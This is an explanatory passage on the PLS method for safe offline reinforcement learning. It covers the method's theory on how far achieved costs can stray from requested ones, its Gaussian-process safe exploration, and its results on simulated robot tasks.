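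The policy may not achieve what the operator requests. One reason is luck. In the earlier example where the shortcut costs 4 on one trip in four, the only logged trips with a reward of 1 and no cost are lucky shortcut trips. A request for those totals therefore makes the policy take the shortcut, at an average cost of 1. Wachi and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is nearly deterministic. They also assume that the requested totals have a positive probability density in the data. Their theorem then says that

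actual totals ≈ requested totals + (H²/√n) × F(request) + a small bias

where n is the number of trajectories and F is a smooth random function. The middle term can be large. With H = 100 and n = 10,000, the factor H²/√n is 100, which is as large as the highest possible total.

Because F is smooth, trying one request provides information about similar ones. PLS uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried request and how uncertain that prediction is. Like StepMix, PLS starts from something known to be safe, in this case a cautious request. It tries another request only if a high estimate of that request's cost is within the limit.

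Suppose the limit is 20, the high estimate for the current request is 12, and the cost can change by at most 2 per unit of distance between requests. PLS can then consider requests up to 4 units away. After exploring the safe requests, it searches for the one with the highest reward.

With probability at least 1 − Δ, every request PLS tries has an expected cost within the limit. The user chooses Δ, the failure probability. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit, and Wachi and colleagues warn that a few unsafe trials may occur in practice because the statistical model may be inaccurate.

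In the main comparison, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost was within the limit on all nine simulated tasks. In a task where a four-legged robot moves in a circle, requesting a cost equal to the limit produced a cost 2.23 times the limit. PLS reduced the cost to 0.77 times the limit, and the normalised reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41. In a hopping task, the original request was too cautious, and PLS raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83 while staying within the limit. The other methods had no online trials, so the comparison favours PLS.

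PLS finds a nearly optimal request, but the resulting policy may be far from optimal. If the log contains only road trips, the network has no examples of taking the shortcut, so changing the request is unlikely to make it take one.
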